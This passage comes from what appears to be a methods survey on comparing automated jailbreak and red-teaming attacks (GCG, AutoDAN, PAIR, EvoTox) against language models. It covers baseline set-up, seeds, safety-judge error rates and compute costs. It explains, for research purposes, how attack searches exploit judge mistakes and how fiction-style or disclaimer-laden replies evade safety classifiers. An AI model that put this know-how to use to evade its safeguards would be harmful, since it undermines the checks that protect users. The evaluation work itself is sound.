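A baseline's score can also depend heavily on who sets it up. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench prompts and varied details that papers often leave out. Their reference version used Meta's recommended conversation template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and had an ASR of 0.77. With the default template from the Hugging Face library, the ASR rose to 0.85. When they stored the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory,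 it fell to 0.71.

A careful researcher might choose any of these set-ups. A new method with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.80 would beat GCG in one laboratory and lose to it in another. With only 100 prompts, chance may explain some of the smaller differences, but probably not the largest. When Beyer and colleagues left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, the ASR dropped to 0.47.

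Some implementation mistakes are very hard to notice. Llama 2 begins every reply with a token for a blank space. GCG searches for a prompt that will produce a particular opening, and if the programmer leaves out the blank, it searches for a prompt that produces an opening the model would almost never write. In a test on Llama 2 7B, the ASR was 91% with the token and 63% without it. The program runs without an error message either way, and the blank disappears when software converts the tokens back into text, so reading the replies doesn't reveal the problem.

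Mistakes can also favour a baseline. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used implementations of GCG, including HarmBench's, often let through token sequences that no user could produce by typing. These count as successes in the experiment, even though a real attacker couldn't use them.

Two papers can use the same name for different programs. Boreiko and colleagues ran AutoDAN with the help of a language model, Mixtral 8x7B. The AutoDAN in the EvoTox study uses no language model to write its prompts and instead makes simple changes such as swapping words for synonyms. Neither choice is necessarily wrong, but readers can infer little about one version from a result against the other.

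The best protection against setting up a baseline wrongly is to reproduce its published result on its original target model before using it in a new comparison. If the new result doesn't match, the set-up probably differs somewhere. Shared toolkits such as HarmBench help, but Beyer and colleagues report that many researchers still write their own code because they find the toolkits inflexible, unreliable or hard to learn. Publishing the exact settings used with that code at least lets others find any mistakes.

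### Equal tuning and equal access

Default settings often make comparisons unfair. Papers usually run GCG with its default number of search steps, which is large, and then describe it as slow. Beyer and colleagues found that it reaches a high ASR with far fewer steps. Defaults can also suit some target models better than others. HarmBench supplies the opening phrases that methods like GCG try to elicit, and nearly all of these phrases follow one pattern. Beyer and colleagues found large differences in how likely models were to open a reply that way when the request was harmless. A model that rarely does so is harder for the baseline to attack, for reasons unrelated to safety.

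A reasonable rule is to give every method the same number of trial configurations, or the same number of hours of a researcher's time, and to report what was tried. The trials should use different goals from the final test. Schloegel and colleagues pass on similar advice for fuzzing, where researchers can split a benchmark into one part for tuning and another for the final comparison. Without this split, a method with many adjustable settings has more chances to fit the test by luck.

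A fair comparison also has to account for how much access each method has to the target model's internals. GCG needs the model's parameters, AutoDAN needs next-word probabilities, and PAIR needs only the replies. If a method that uses only replies beats one that uses the parameters, the result is more impressive because it had less information, but if it loses, that difference may be the whole reason. Testing all methods on an open model, as Boreiko and colleagues did, gives each the access it needs, but the ranking may not apply to a closed commercial model, where some of the methods can't run.

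### Starting from the same seeds

A good starting point can account for much of a search's success. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) provide the clearest evidence in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*. They examined 32 fuzzing papers, found problems in every evaluation, and ran their own experiments to see whether such problems could change a conclusion. They compared AFL, the most common baseline, with AFLFast, a newer fuzzer based on it. They also tested AFL with its feedback switched off, so that it altered inputs blindly.

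The table gives the median number of crashes after 24 hours for runs that started from an empty file and runs that started from one valid file the researchers had made. The programs tested were nm, which lists the contents of compiled code, and FFmpeg, which processes video.

| Program and fuzzer | Empty file | One valid file |
|---|---|---|
| nm, AFL | 448 | 23 |
| nm, AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |
| FFmpeg, AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
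| FFmpeg, AFLFast | 369.5 | 129 |
| FFmpeg, AFL without feedback | 0 | 5,000 |

On nm, AFLFast found nearly three times as many crashes as AFL from the empty file and almost the same number from the valid one. On FFmpeg, the blind fuzzer went from finding nothing to finding about 39 times as many crashes as AFLFast and 49 times as many as AFL. A paper that tested only one seed could have reported any of these outcomes as a general result. Crashes are an imperfect measure because thousands can come from one bug, so 5,000 crashes don't mean the blind fuzzer found the most bugs. But many papers at the time used such counts to decide which fuzzer was better.

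Run length also affected which fuzzer found more crashes. With three sample files as seeds, AFLFast found a median of four crashes in nm after six hours, while AFL found none. After 24 hours, the medians were eight for AFLFast and 14 for AFL. Both differences were statistically significant.

In red teaming, the seeds are usually harmful questions from a public list. If methods start from different lists, their results may differ only because one list covers more provocative topics. It is safer to give every method the same seeds and to repeat the comparison with a second, different set. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) describes a test framework that does this for fuzzers, using a set of sample inputs and, separately, an empty file, because users may not have good samples for the program they want to test. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to an empty file might be a greeting or an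 everyday question. A method that still works from such a seed depends less on its seeds.

Publishing guidelines has not been enough to make researchers follow these rules. Schloegel and colleagues studied 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that many disregarded the guidelines Klees and colleagues had already issued. Klees and colleagues had called for a sufficient number of runs and used 30 themselves, but later papers used three to 20. Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers and could not fully confirm them.

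### EvoTox's baselines

Corbo and colleagues tested EvoTox against more kinds of baseline than many papers do, and with equal budgets. The comparison's weaknesses are in what the baselines were designed to do and which ones they left out.

None of the five baselines searches for toxic replies. AutoDAN, the only one that searches at all, tries to avoid refusals. Corbo and colleagues acknowledge this difference in aims, but a comparison like the one by Boreiko and colleagues would also have adapted AutoDAN to the new task, for instance by letting its evolutionary search use the toxicity score. The published comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that a search for toxicity finds more toxicity than a search for compliance, but it can't show that EvoTox searches better.

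The EvoTox evaluation also has no baseline that samples the seed repeatedly, though this probably matters less than it seems. Its random baseline sends fifty questions drawn from the same pool as EvoTox's seeds. Sending one randomly chosen question fifty times would, on average, be no more likely to produce a highly toxic reply. Suppose the pool has n questions, question i produces such a reply with probability pᵢ, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. Fifty random draws succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p̄)⁵⁰. Fifty repeats of one random question succeed with an average probability of 1 − (1/n) Σ (1 − pᵢ)⁵⁰, which is never larger, because some sessions use all their attempts on a question that is very unlikely to work. Since EvoTox clearly beat the random draws, it should also beat repeated sampling.

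A more serious omission is unguided rewriting, with no selection between generations. Each EvoTox rewrite comes with an instruction to lean towards some kind of toxic reply, and fifty such rewrites of the seed might already produce far more toxic replies than plain questions do. Corbo and colleagues show that scores climb from one generation to the next, but EvoTox keeps the old parent unless a rewrite at least equals its score, so the best score so far can never fall. Unguided rewriting would also produce a rising curve if we plotted its best score so far. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of EvoTox's advantage comes from the evolutionary search and how much from the instruction.

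The generator without safety training helps only EvoTox, since the fixed prompts need no generator and this version of AutoDAN uses no language model. This help doesn't explain the overall result, because EvoTox also beat every baseline when each target model was its own generator. But a fairer baseline for the sessions with the separate generator would be another rewriting method that uses the same generator, such as PAIR adapted to look for toxicity. PAIR would also have run on DeepSeek V3, where the lack of access ruled out AutoDAN and left no automated baseline.

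EvoTox was tuned slightly more than AutoDAN. Corbo and colleagues used trial runs to choose EvoTox's number of generations, its gaslighting threshold and how to combine Perspective's six scores, though they did not search for its best settings. They describe no similar trials for AutoDAN. EvoTox stops improving at roughly the limit of fifty tests, but AutoDAN may need more.

EvoTox's four versions partly make up for the missing baselines, because each adds a part that the plain version lacks. The versions that tell the generator the last score, with or without gaslighting, matched the plain version on average but had higher peaks. Corbo and colleagues report that the plain version had the top score in 9% of cases (one of the eleven pairings of target and generator), the version with the last score in 36% (four) and the version with gaslighting in 54% (six). Each peak is a single reply out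 of 100 sessions, so a few lucky replies could change the order.

### Comparing programs with people

People who write their own attacks are an important baseline because companies still rely on them, but they are difficult to compare with a program. Their skill varies widely, and an open competition attracts experts, beginners and participants who submit the same attack repeatedly, so the average success rate can be much lower than a good tester's. Each attempt also takes a person far longer than a program, which may send hundreds of prompts while the person writes one. Measuring success per attempt therefore favours people, although measuring it per hour may favour the program.

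Nasr and colleagues made the comparison on 29 scenarios, each combining a task for an AI agent with a particular model and defence. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, with up to 800 attempts at each. As a group, the participants also needed fewer attempts.

But the group had a large advantage in numbers. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. This is the best-of-K effect again, with people in place of replies. Nasr and colleagues note that the search's results varied a lot between runs and that several independent runs would probably have raised its score.

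Comparing the search with individuals gives a much closer result. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This comparison is still uneven because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Three people are also too few to represent expert testers, and those who attempt every scenario may not be typical. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a more capable model might now do better.

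There is good evidence that a large crowd of people beats a single run of an automated red-teaming program, but little good evidence that one tester beats one program. To settle whether one tester does, researchers would need to recruit testers of known skill, give each the same number of attempts per scenario, and run the program as many times as there are testers.

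## Checking the judge

A comparison can rank methods wrongly even when every method gets the same goals, budget and care, because the judge decides which replies count as successes. Using the same judge for every method doesn't solve this if the judge makes more mistakes on some methods' replies than on others'.

### How errors change a success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. In the library test, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 would correctly flag nine in ten replies that give the murderer away and wrongly flag one in ten that don't.

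Let α be the true success rate, the one a perfect judge would report. Real successes make up a share α of the replies, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge counts a fraction FPR of those. The measured rate is therefore, on average,

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that equal accuracy isn't enough for a fair comparison. In their example, a judge is right about 80% of the replies from each of two target models, yet reports 46% for one and 60% for the other when both true rates are 50%. The same can happen with two attack methods. These error rates would produce the figures:

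| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Method B looks 14 points stronger, and testing more goals would only make the false difference look more certain. Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the damage by solving the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

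For method A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for method B (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5.

The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. Researchers have to estimate both rates from labelled replies, and an FPR of 0.16 estimated from 50 real failures is typically off by about five points. For method A, an error of that size moves the corrected rate by four or five points. If the judge's rates were 0.55 and 0.45, an FPR estimate five points too high would move the corrected rate from 0.5 to 0, and one five points too low would move it to 0.67. If the two rates are equal, the judge's verdicts are unrelated to which replies succeeded, so no formula can recover the true success rate from them.

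False positives distort the ASR most when real successes are rare. With a true success rate of 2%, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected ASR is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the counted successes are mistakes. The formula above assumes one reply per goal, but false positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. Under a best-of-50 ASR, a judge with an FPR of only 1% and independent errors would record a success on 39% of the goals where the method never succeeded.

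### Why errors differ between methods

Unusual prompts tend to produce unusual replies, and judges make more mistakes on text unlike what they were built for. Chouldechova and colleagues give several examples. Generation Exploitation reports that its judge counted replies containing only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text as successful attacks. Attacks that append gibberish may confuse a target model into giving rambling, invented answers that common judges can mistake for compliance. Translation attacks pose another problem because developers train and test most judge models on English, as Beyer and colleagues point out.

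*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to pick out five kinds of failed reply, then measured how often six judging systems counted each kind as a success. HarmBench's judge counted 13% of the replies that offered only general advice, 36% of the garbled ones and 64% of those that just restated the request in other words. A few of these replies contained some harmful information, so the true error rates are probably a little lower. Still, a method that mostly draws out restatements would gain far more from this judge's mistakes than one that mostly draws out general advice.

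Judges can also undercount a method's successes. Replies to PAIR's prompts often came with safety disclaimers and an educational framing, and Huang and colleagues found that existing judges sometimes misclassified such replies as harmless. Another method, DeepInception, sets its requests inside fiction, and the irrelevant story details had a similar effect.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, isolated the effect of style. They took 100 replies with existing human labels, half of them harmful, and used a language model to rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in at least 99% of cases for every style, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the replies seemed to human readers.

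Changing the style of the replies changed the verdicts of some of the four judges tested. HarmBench's judge missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful stories but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Bulleted lists made little difference to any of the judges. The test included only 50 harmful replies, so the increase for HarmBench's judge amounts to twelve replies, and its exact size is uncertain.

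An effect of that size could easily decide a comparison. The FPR of HarmBench's judge also fell on stories, from 0.22 to 0.14. By the formula above, a method that truly succeeds half the time would score 55% if its replies looked like the originals and 39% if they looked like stories. Attacks that ask for fiction are common, so a good method could realistically lose a comparison because of the judge's errors on stories.

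### Near chance or near perfect?

Published audits disagree widely about how good judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is among the most pessimistic. It covers five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench goals and 6,642 human labels. The labels ran from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything from 3 (partial compliance) upwards counted as harmful. The main test kept 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each pairing of attack and model, so guessing would be right half the time.

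Four judges did little better than that, with an average accuracy of 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). HarmBench's judge was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unaltered requests, though it reached 58% on Gemma 27B's. Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's replies, JailJudge had between a 48% and a 64% chance of scoring a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one, depending on the attack.

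Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to be wrong about the same replies. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time.

Huang and colleagues found almost the opposite. Two experts independently labelled 700 items drawn at random from 32,491, and three language-model judges agreed with them on 88.5% to 97.1% of the items. The experts agreed with each other on 93.4%, so the judges did about as well as a second expert. In the tests by Eiras and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 70% to 93% before any restyling.

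The choice of judges can't explain the whole disagreement between *Know Thy Judge* and *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because both include HarmBench's judge and Llama Guard 3. These two judges scored 83% and 92% in the first paper, while average accuracy in the second was close to chance. The replies being judged were very different in the two papers.

The most likely explanation is how *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected its replies. To save money, the researchers first ran every reply through another judge, StrongREJECT, and had people rate only those it classed as harmful. People rated 1,437 of these 6,642 replies as harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every harmless reply in the sample, and the filter had removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise.

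The same judge could produce both kinds of result. Suppose an attack draws 900 obvious refusals, all of which the judge labels correctly, and 100 difficult replies, of which it labels 57 correctly. Its accuracy would be about 96% on a random sample of all the replies and 57% on the difficult ones.

Random samples have the opposite weakness, because most of the attacks in them fail. The ten attacks in *GuidedBench* met only about 13% of the benchmark's criteria on average, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with people most of the time. The judges also had an easier task, because they only had to look for items on a checklist. Huang and colleagues wrote one for each question, with 4.3 points on average, listing the specific things and steps a harmful answer would have to contain. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated how willing the model was to comply, whether or not its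 instructions would have worked, which leaves more room for disagreement.

The claim that judges are no better than a coin toss is too strong if it is meant to cover every reply an attack gets. But the difficult replies matter most when comparing strong attacks, because obvious refusals don't raise any attack's success rate. High agreement on a random sample gives little assurance that a judge scores those difficult replies correctly.

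*A Coin Flip for Safety* also proposes keeping only goals that are easy to judge. Keeping the 41 best goals raised average judge accuracy to 70%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the goals using the same labels they measured accuracy on. Dropping the other goals also changes what is being estimated, and an attack that works mainly on hard-to-judge goals would lose its advantage.

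### Searching against the judge

A search guided by a judge's scores can exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target model's. If the judge mistakenly gives one of fifty harmless replies a high score, an iterative method will rewrite the prompt that produced that reply and keep the versions that lead the judge to make the same mistake.

Sampling alone can have much the same effect. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* randomly alters the letters of a request, up to 10,000 times per goal. In one comparison, it had the highest judged ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are really harmful). Feng and colleagues used different judges, but some of the late gain they measured for the same kind of attack could also be accumulated false positives.

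Multiplying ASR by precision corrects it only roughly. With one reply per goal, the product equals TPR × α, so the correction removes false positives but does not restore the successes the judge missed. In the earlier example, method A would get 0.38 and method B 0.45, instead of 0.5 for both. With many replies per goal, the correction can also be too large, because a goal with several flagged replies is more likely to include a real success than a goal with only one flagged reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

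The evidence on methods that learn from a judge's scores is more mixed. One of the five attacks, GCG-REINFORCE, feeds those scores back into its search, and JailJudge did worst on the replies it drew from Llama 3.1 8B (the 0.48 mentioned above). People also judged replies from late in a search to be no more harmful than early ones, which the researchers took as a sign that attacks may be optimizing for noise in the judge's scores. But people only saw replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, so an attack could produce many more harmful replies as it went on while the harmful share of the flagged ones stayed the same.

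EvoTox is exposed to this problem because Corbo and colleagues use Perspective both to guide the search and to score the result. The baselines share part of the advantage, since Perspective also selects their best reply from each session of fifty tests, but only EvoTox uses earlier scores to guide later prompts. It also keeps a parent's score without testing the prompt again, so a prompt that once received a mistakenly high score can remain the parent for the rest of the session.

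The search could have learned to exploit a specific mistake in Perspective's scoring. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that in Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic just because they named an identity. Later studies found that Perspective still flagged too much text by and about gay and transgender people. Some of the wins by EvoTox's racist and homophobic rewrites may therefore have come from replies that merely mentioned minorities.

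### What the experts rated

To check whether the replies were really toxic, Corbo and colleagues had 30 psychologists and psychotherapists with two to 25 years of experience rate them. They drew 30 replies at random from the last generations of EvoTox's sessions and added the 30 replies to the seed prompts those sessions had started from. They split the 60 replies into two surveys, each with 15 of each kind in random order. Fifteen experts answered each survey, rating every reply from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic).

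Replies to evolved prompts had an average rating of 4.5, compared with 1.6 for replies to seed prompts. Â was 0.99, so a reply to an evolved prompt almost always had a higher rating than a reply to a seed prompt. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42 in one survey and 0.43 in the other, values usually considered moderate. This is less worrying than it sounds because this kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as just as much a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, so experts can agree that a reply is toxic and still lower kappa by differing over how extreme it is.

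These ratings are good evidence that EvoTox did not succeed mainly by getting high Perspective scores for harmless text. If harmless mentions of minorities had scored highest in many sessions, the average rating would have been much lower. The ratings also suggest that Perspective's scores were too low. In trial runs, its average score levelled off at only about 0.35, yet the experts placed the final replies between "very" and "extremely" toxic.

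The ratings can't confirm that EvoTox beats the rival methods. In their introduction, Corbo and colleagues write that people found its replies more toxic than those of "the baseline methods", but the only baseline replies the experts rated came from seed prompts, not from AutoDAN, the jailbreak templates or the other prompt sets. If Perspective missed toxic replies from those methods more often than it missed EvoTox's, the published gap is too wide, and the surveys could not have detected this. Even the comparison with seeds favours EvoTox somewhat, because each evolved prompt was chosen through a search of up to fifty replies, while the seed's reply was not selected for toxicity. Mixing thirty replies from each rival method into the same surveys would have tested the claim directly. The experts were also all Western European, and Corbo and colleagues do not extend the result to other cultures.

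### Replication after Perspective closes

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will close at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access or larger quotas after February, so teams that did not already have access can already no longer run EvoTox as published. Jigsaw also offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Even with access, an exact replication was never certain. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a fixed version number. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a well-known set of about 100,000 prompts that Perspective had scored by September 2020. When they rescored the set in February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

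Rankings also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored saved replies from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. One model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the share of toxic replies, though its replies were the same. Comparisons within the EvoTox study are safer, provided that Perspective scored all the methods at about the same time. Comparing EvoTox's published scores with a new method's scores would be unsafe even if both came from Perspective.

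Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, about the length of a short paragraph. The official documentation does not mention this limit. Chatbot replies are often longer, so unless a study split them before scoring, any toxic text after that point did not count. The study would then have underestimated a method whose replies began politely and turned toxic later.

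Researchers can still use a different judge to rescore saved replies, which tests whether the published ranking depends on Perspective. They can also rerun the search with the new judge guiding it, but the search will follow a different path, so the result is a new experiment on the same method rather than a replication. To help with the change, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Anyone proposing a successor can check how closely it matches those scores, though a close match would mean that it also shares Perspective's mistakes.

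The obvious replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects the same notion of toxicity. Shelar and Desell switched to OpenAI's moderation tool, but it is available under a name that always points to the latest model, so it could change without notice, as Perspective did. Hartmann and colleagues advise using open models with fixed versions, and publishing the settings and instructions of any language model used as a judge. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the replies, with their scores and the date of scoring. The replies are the most valuable of these to publish, because any later judge can score them.

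### A procedure for checking a judge

1. **Write down what counts as a success before seeing any results.** For harmful help, this can be a checklist for each goal, like those in *GuidedBench*. For toxicity, it can be a scale with a description of each level.

2. **Sample replies from every method on every target model, including replies the judge rejected.** Labelling only the flagged replies reveals the false positives but not the successes the judge missed. If the comparison uses a best-of-K ASR, pick a sample of goals and label several replies for each, flagged and unflagged.

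3. **Label the replies blind.** Mix the methods together and remove their names and the judge's verdicts. Show the labellers the original request instead of the rewritten prompt, which would give the method away. At least two people should label each reply independently, so that the report can include how often they agreed.

4. **Estimate the true rate for each method.** Suppose the judge flags 300 of a method's 1,000 replies. People label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies, chosen at random, and find 75 and 5 real successes. The estimated true rate is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.26, with a margin of about four points either way. This calculation never divides by TPR − FPR, so it stays stable even when the judge is poor.

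5. **Report the judge's error rates separately for each method and target model**, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. In the example, the judge catches 0.225 of the 0.26, a TPR of about 0.87, and wrongly flags 0.075 of the remaining 0.74, an FPR of about 0.10. If another method's rates are clearly different, compare the corrected rates instead of the raw ones.

6. **Score all the replies again with a second judge that played no part in any search.** It should not have learned from the first judge's labels either, or it will repeat many of the same mistakes. If the two judges rank the methods differently, have people label more of the replies on which they disagree, and base the ranking on those labels.

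## Counting what a method costs

A tester choosing a red-teaming method needs to know what resources it uses as well as how often it succeeds. Papers often report resource use in only one unit, and the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran many attack methods against GPT-5.2 and counted both calls and tokens. AutoDAN made 9,406 calls, about eight times as many as Crescendo, a method that holds a conversation with the target, but used fewer tokens (5.14 million against 6.11 million). Each call in a conversation normally includes all the earlier turns, so Crescendo's calls were much longer.

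Methods that used more tokens did not reliably succeed more often. GPTFuzzer used the most, 9.44 million, and achieved 11% of its goals, while FlipAttack achieved 13.5% with fewer than 200,000.

### What each unit leaves out

The simplest unit is the test case. EvoTox, for example, sets a budget of fifty test cases. Counting test cases leaves out the generator's work and treats a one-line question and a ten-page prompt as equal. Counting calls to the target model has the same problems, though it is useful when a provider limits requests per minute.

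Token counts reflect the length of the text and can cover every model involved. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up the input and output tokens of the generator, the target and the judge. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack with the settings from its original paper. Because the resulting budgets differ widely, it plots ASR against mean tokens per query. But a token costs more in a large model than in a small one, and output tokens cost more than input tokens.

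Prices reflect some of this. According to *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini costs $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens, but only $0.10 per million for input stored from an earlier request. Long requests can cost more per token. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) notes that the input price of GPT-6 Astra doubles for requests of more than 272,000 tokens. Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers usually charge for it as output. *CroissantMiner* (2026), which describes a tool for extracting dataset information from papers, warns that its costs for Google's Gemini are too low because it had no record of this hidden reasoning.

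Prices also change, so a cost in dollars needs a date. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) applies DeepSeek's prices of September 23, 2026 to every run. This makes the runs' costs comparable, even though the totals differ from the actual bills.

Running a model on a researcher's own machine incurs no API charges, which are the fees for using a hosted model through its programming interface. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), which tests AI systems on simulated biomedical research, therefore lists GPU-hours as well as API charges. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Qwen3 8B had no API charges but used 5.29 GPU-hours, which the paper values at $13.22. Processors differ greatly in speed, so a GPU-hour count means little unless the report names the type of processor.

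Wall-clock time, the time that passes from start to finish, is easy to measure but hard to compare between laboratories because it depends on the processors, network delays and how many calls run at once.

### Estimating computation

Researchers who want a measure that doesn't depend on hardware or prices estimate floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a model performs. For a model that processes k tokens, the usual estimate is

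FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × k,

because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Some methods, including GCG, also need a backward pass, which calculates how a change in the prompt would affect the output. Boreiko and colleagues count a backward pass as twice a forward pass, so the two together cost about 6 × parameters × k. The research group Epoch AI puts the ratio close to two in typical deep networks and between one and three more generally.

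Suppose one test uses Llama 3 8B as the target and Vicuna 13B as the generator. The target reads a 100-token prompt and writes a 400-token reply. The generator reads 750 tokens of instructions and examples and writes a 50-token prompt. The target needs 2 × 8 billion × 500 = 8 × 10¹² FLOPs, and the generator needs 2 × 13 billion × 800 ≈ 21 × 10¹² FLOPs.

The table also compares the two models in other units. It excludes the judge and uses GPT-4.1-mini's prices for both models. The time estimates use assumed writing speeds of 40 tokens a second for the target and 25 for the larger generator, and count no time for reading.

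| Unit | Target model | Generator | Cost overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Tokens | 500 | 800 | 160% |
| FLOPs | 8 × 10¹² | 21 × 10¹² | 260% |
| Money | $0.00068 | $0.00038 | 56% |
| Time | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 20% |

All five percentages describe the same test. The token counts are invented, but any generator with long inputs and short outputs would show a similar pattern, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to generate its reply one token at a time. EvoTox's generator gets several worked examples with each request and returns one short prompt, so its overhead is probably much larger in FLOPs than in seconds, the only measure Corbo and colleagues reported.

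Papers also apply the FLOP formula differently. Boreiko and colleagues count both input and output tokens for every model that takes part in the attack. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* counts only output tokens, which would make the generator's FLOP count in the example sixteen times lower.

The same formula shows why GCG is known for needing a lot of compute. In Boreiko and colleagues' set-up, GCG runs for up to 500 steps, and each step does one backward pass and then tries 512 candidate prompts. With 100 tokens per candidate on Llama 2 7B, a full run takes about 500 × (6 + 512 × 2) × 7 billion × 100 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or about 250 times as much as fifty of the tests in the table. The backward passes account for less than 1% of this, so the exact ratio of backward to forward compute hardly matters for GCG, but it matters more for a method that trains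 its own generator.

FLOP estimates need the number of parameters, which companies rarely publish for closed models. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should count only those. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. FLOPs are also a poor guide to speed, since a processor often waits for data from memory. Epoch AI therefore introduced an index in November 2026 that compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOPs per second.

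### EvoTox's overhead

Corbo and colleagues measured how long a single test took and how much of that time the generator, the target and the judge each used. Averaged over its versions, EvoTox took 22% longer per test than the baselines on Mistral, 27% longer on Llama 3 and 35% longer on Vicuna. The target took a median of about 10 seconds and the judge about 0.1 seconds. They conclude that the overhead is limited because the target takes most of the time.

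If the target takes equally long to answer either method's prompts, the calculation is

overhead = generator time / (target time + judge time).

With the typical times above, the three percentages correspond to about 2.2, 2.7 and 3.5 seconds of rewriting per test. These figures are only illustrative, because the paper gives medians for the separate times and averages for the overhead. The percentages depend heavily on how quickly the target answers. The same generators would add 105% to 167% against a model that answers in two seconds, but only 4% to 6% against one that reasons for a minute first. A slower judge would also make EvoTox look better. If the judge took five seconds instead of 0.1, the 27% would fall to 18% with no change in the generator's work.

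Corbo and colleagues write that generator and target times were comparable when Llama 3 was the target. This seems to contradict the 27%, since comparable times would suggest an overhead nearer 100%. The most likely explanation is that the remark is about median times, while the 27% is based on averages. Llama 3 refused more often than the other targets, and refusals tend to be short. Suppose it refused 60% of the time, taking three seconds, and otherwise took 20 seconds to answer. Its median time would be three seconds, close to a generator's 2.7, but its average would be 9.8 seconds and the overhead about 27%.

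Another possible explanation is that Llama 3 answered EvoTox's prompts faster than the baselines' prompts, which would have hidden part of the time the generator took. Average times for each component under each method would show which explanation is right.

The measurements cover only the three smaller targets, which ran on the researchers' desktop machines. Corbo and colleagues left out DeepSeek V3 because they used it through an API and couldn't control its hardware or network delays. That is a good reason not to compare running times, but they could still have counted tokens or charges. Without those, the study doesn't measure the resources used on the target that most resembles a commercial product. The generator without safety training also ran on a different machine from the targets, so part of any difference in time may come from the hardware.

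The published overhead is also based on running tests one after another. EvoTox can send the five rewrites of one generation at the same time, but the next generation has to wait for their scores. The prompts in a fixed list can all be sent at once. With enough hardware, fifty baseline tests could finish in about ten seconds, while EvoTox's ten generations would take over two minutes. EvoTox would then take almost thirteen times as long as the baseline, although the total amount of work would be the same as when the tests run one after another.

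Each attack in *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes about 180 seconds. Most of that goes to three calls to a generator on the researchers' own processor, at about 50 seconds each. The attack also makes three API calls of about ten seconds each, two to the target and one to judge the result. Sending only the original request and judging the reply would take about 20 seconds, so the overhead is about 800%.

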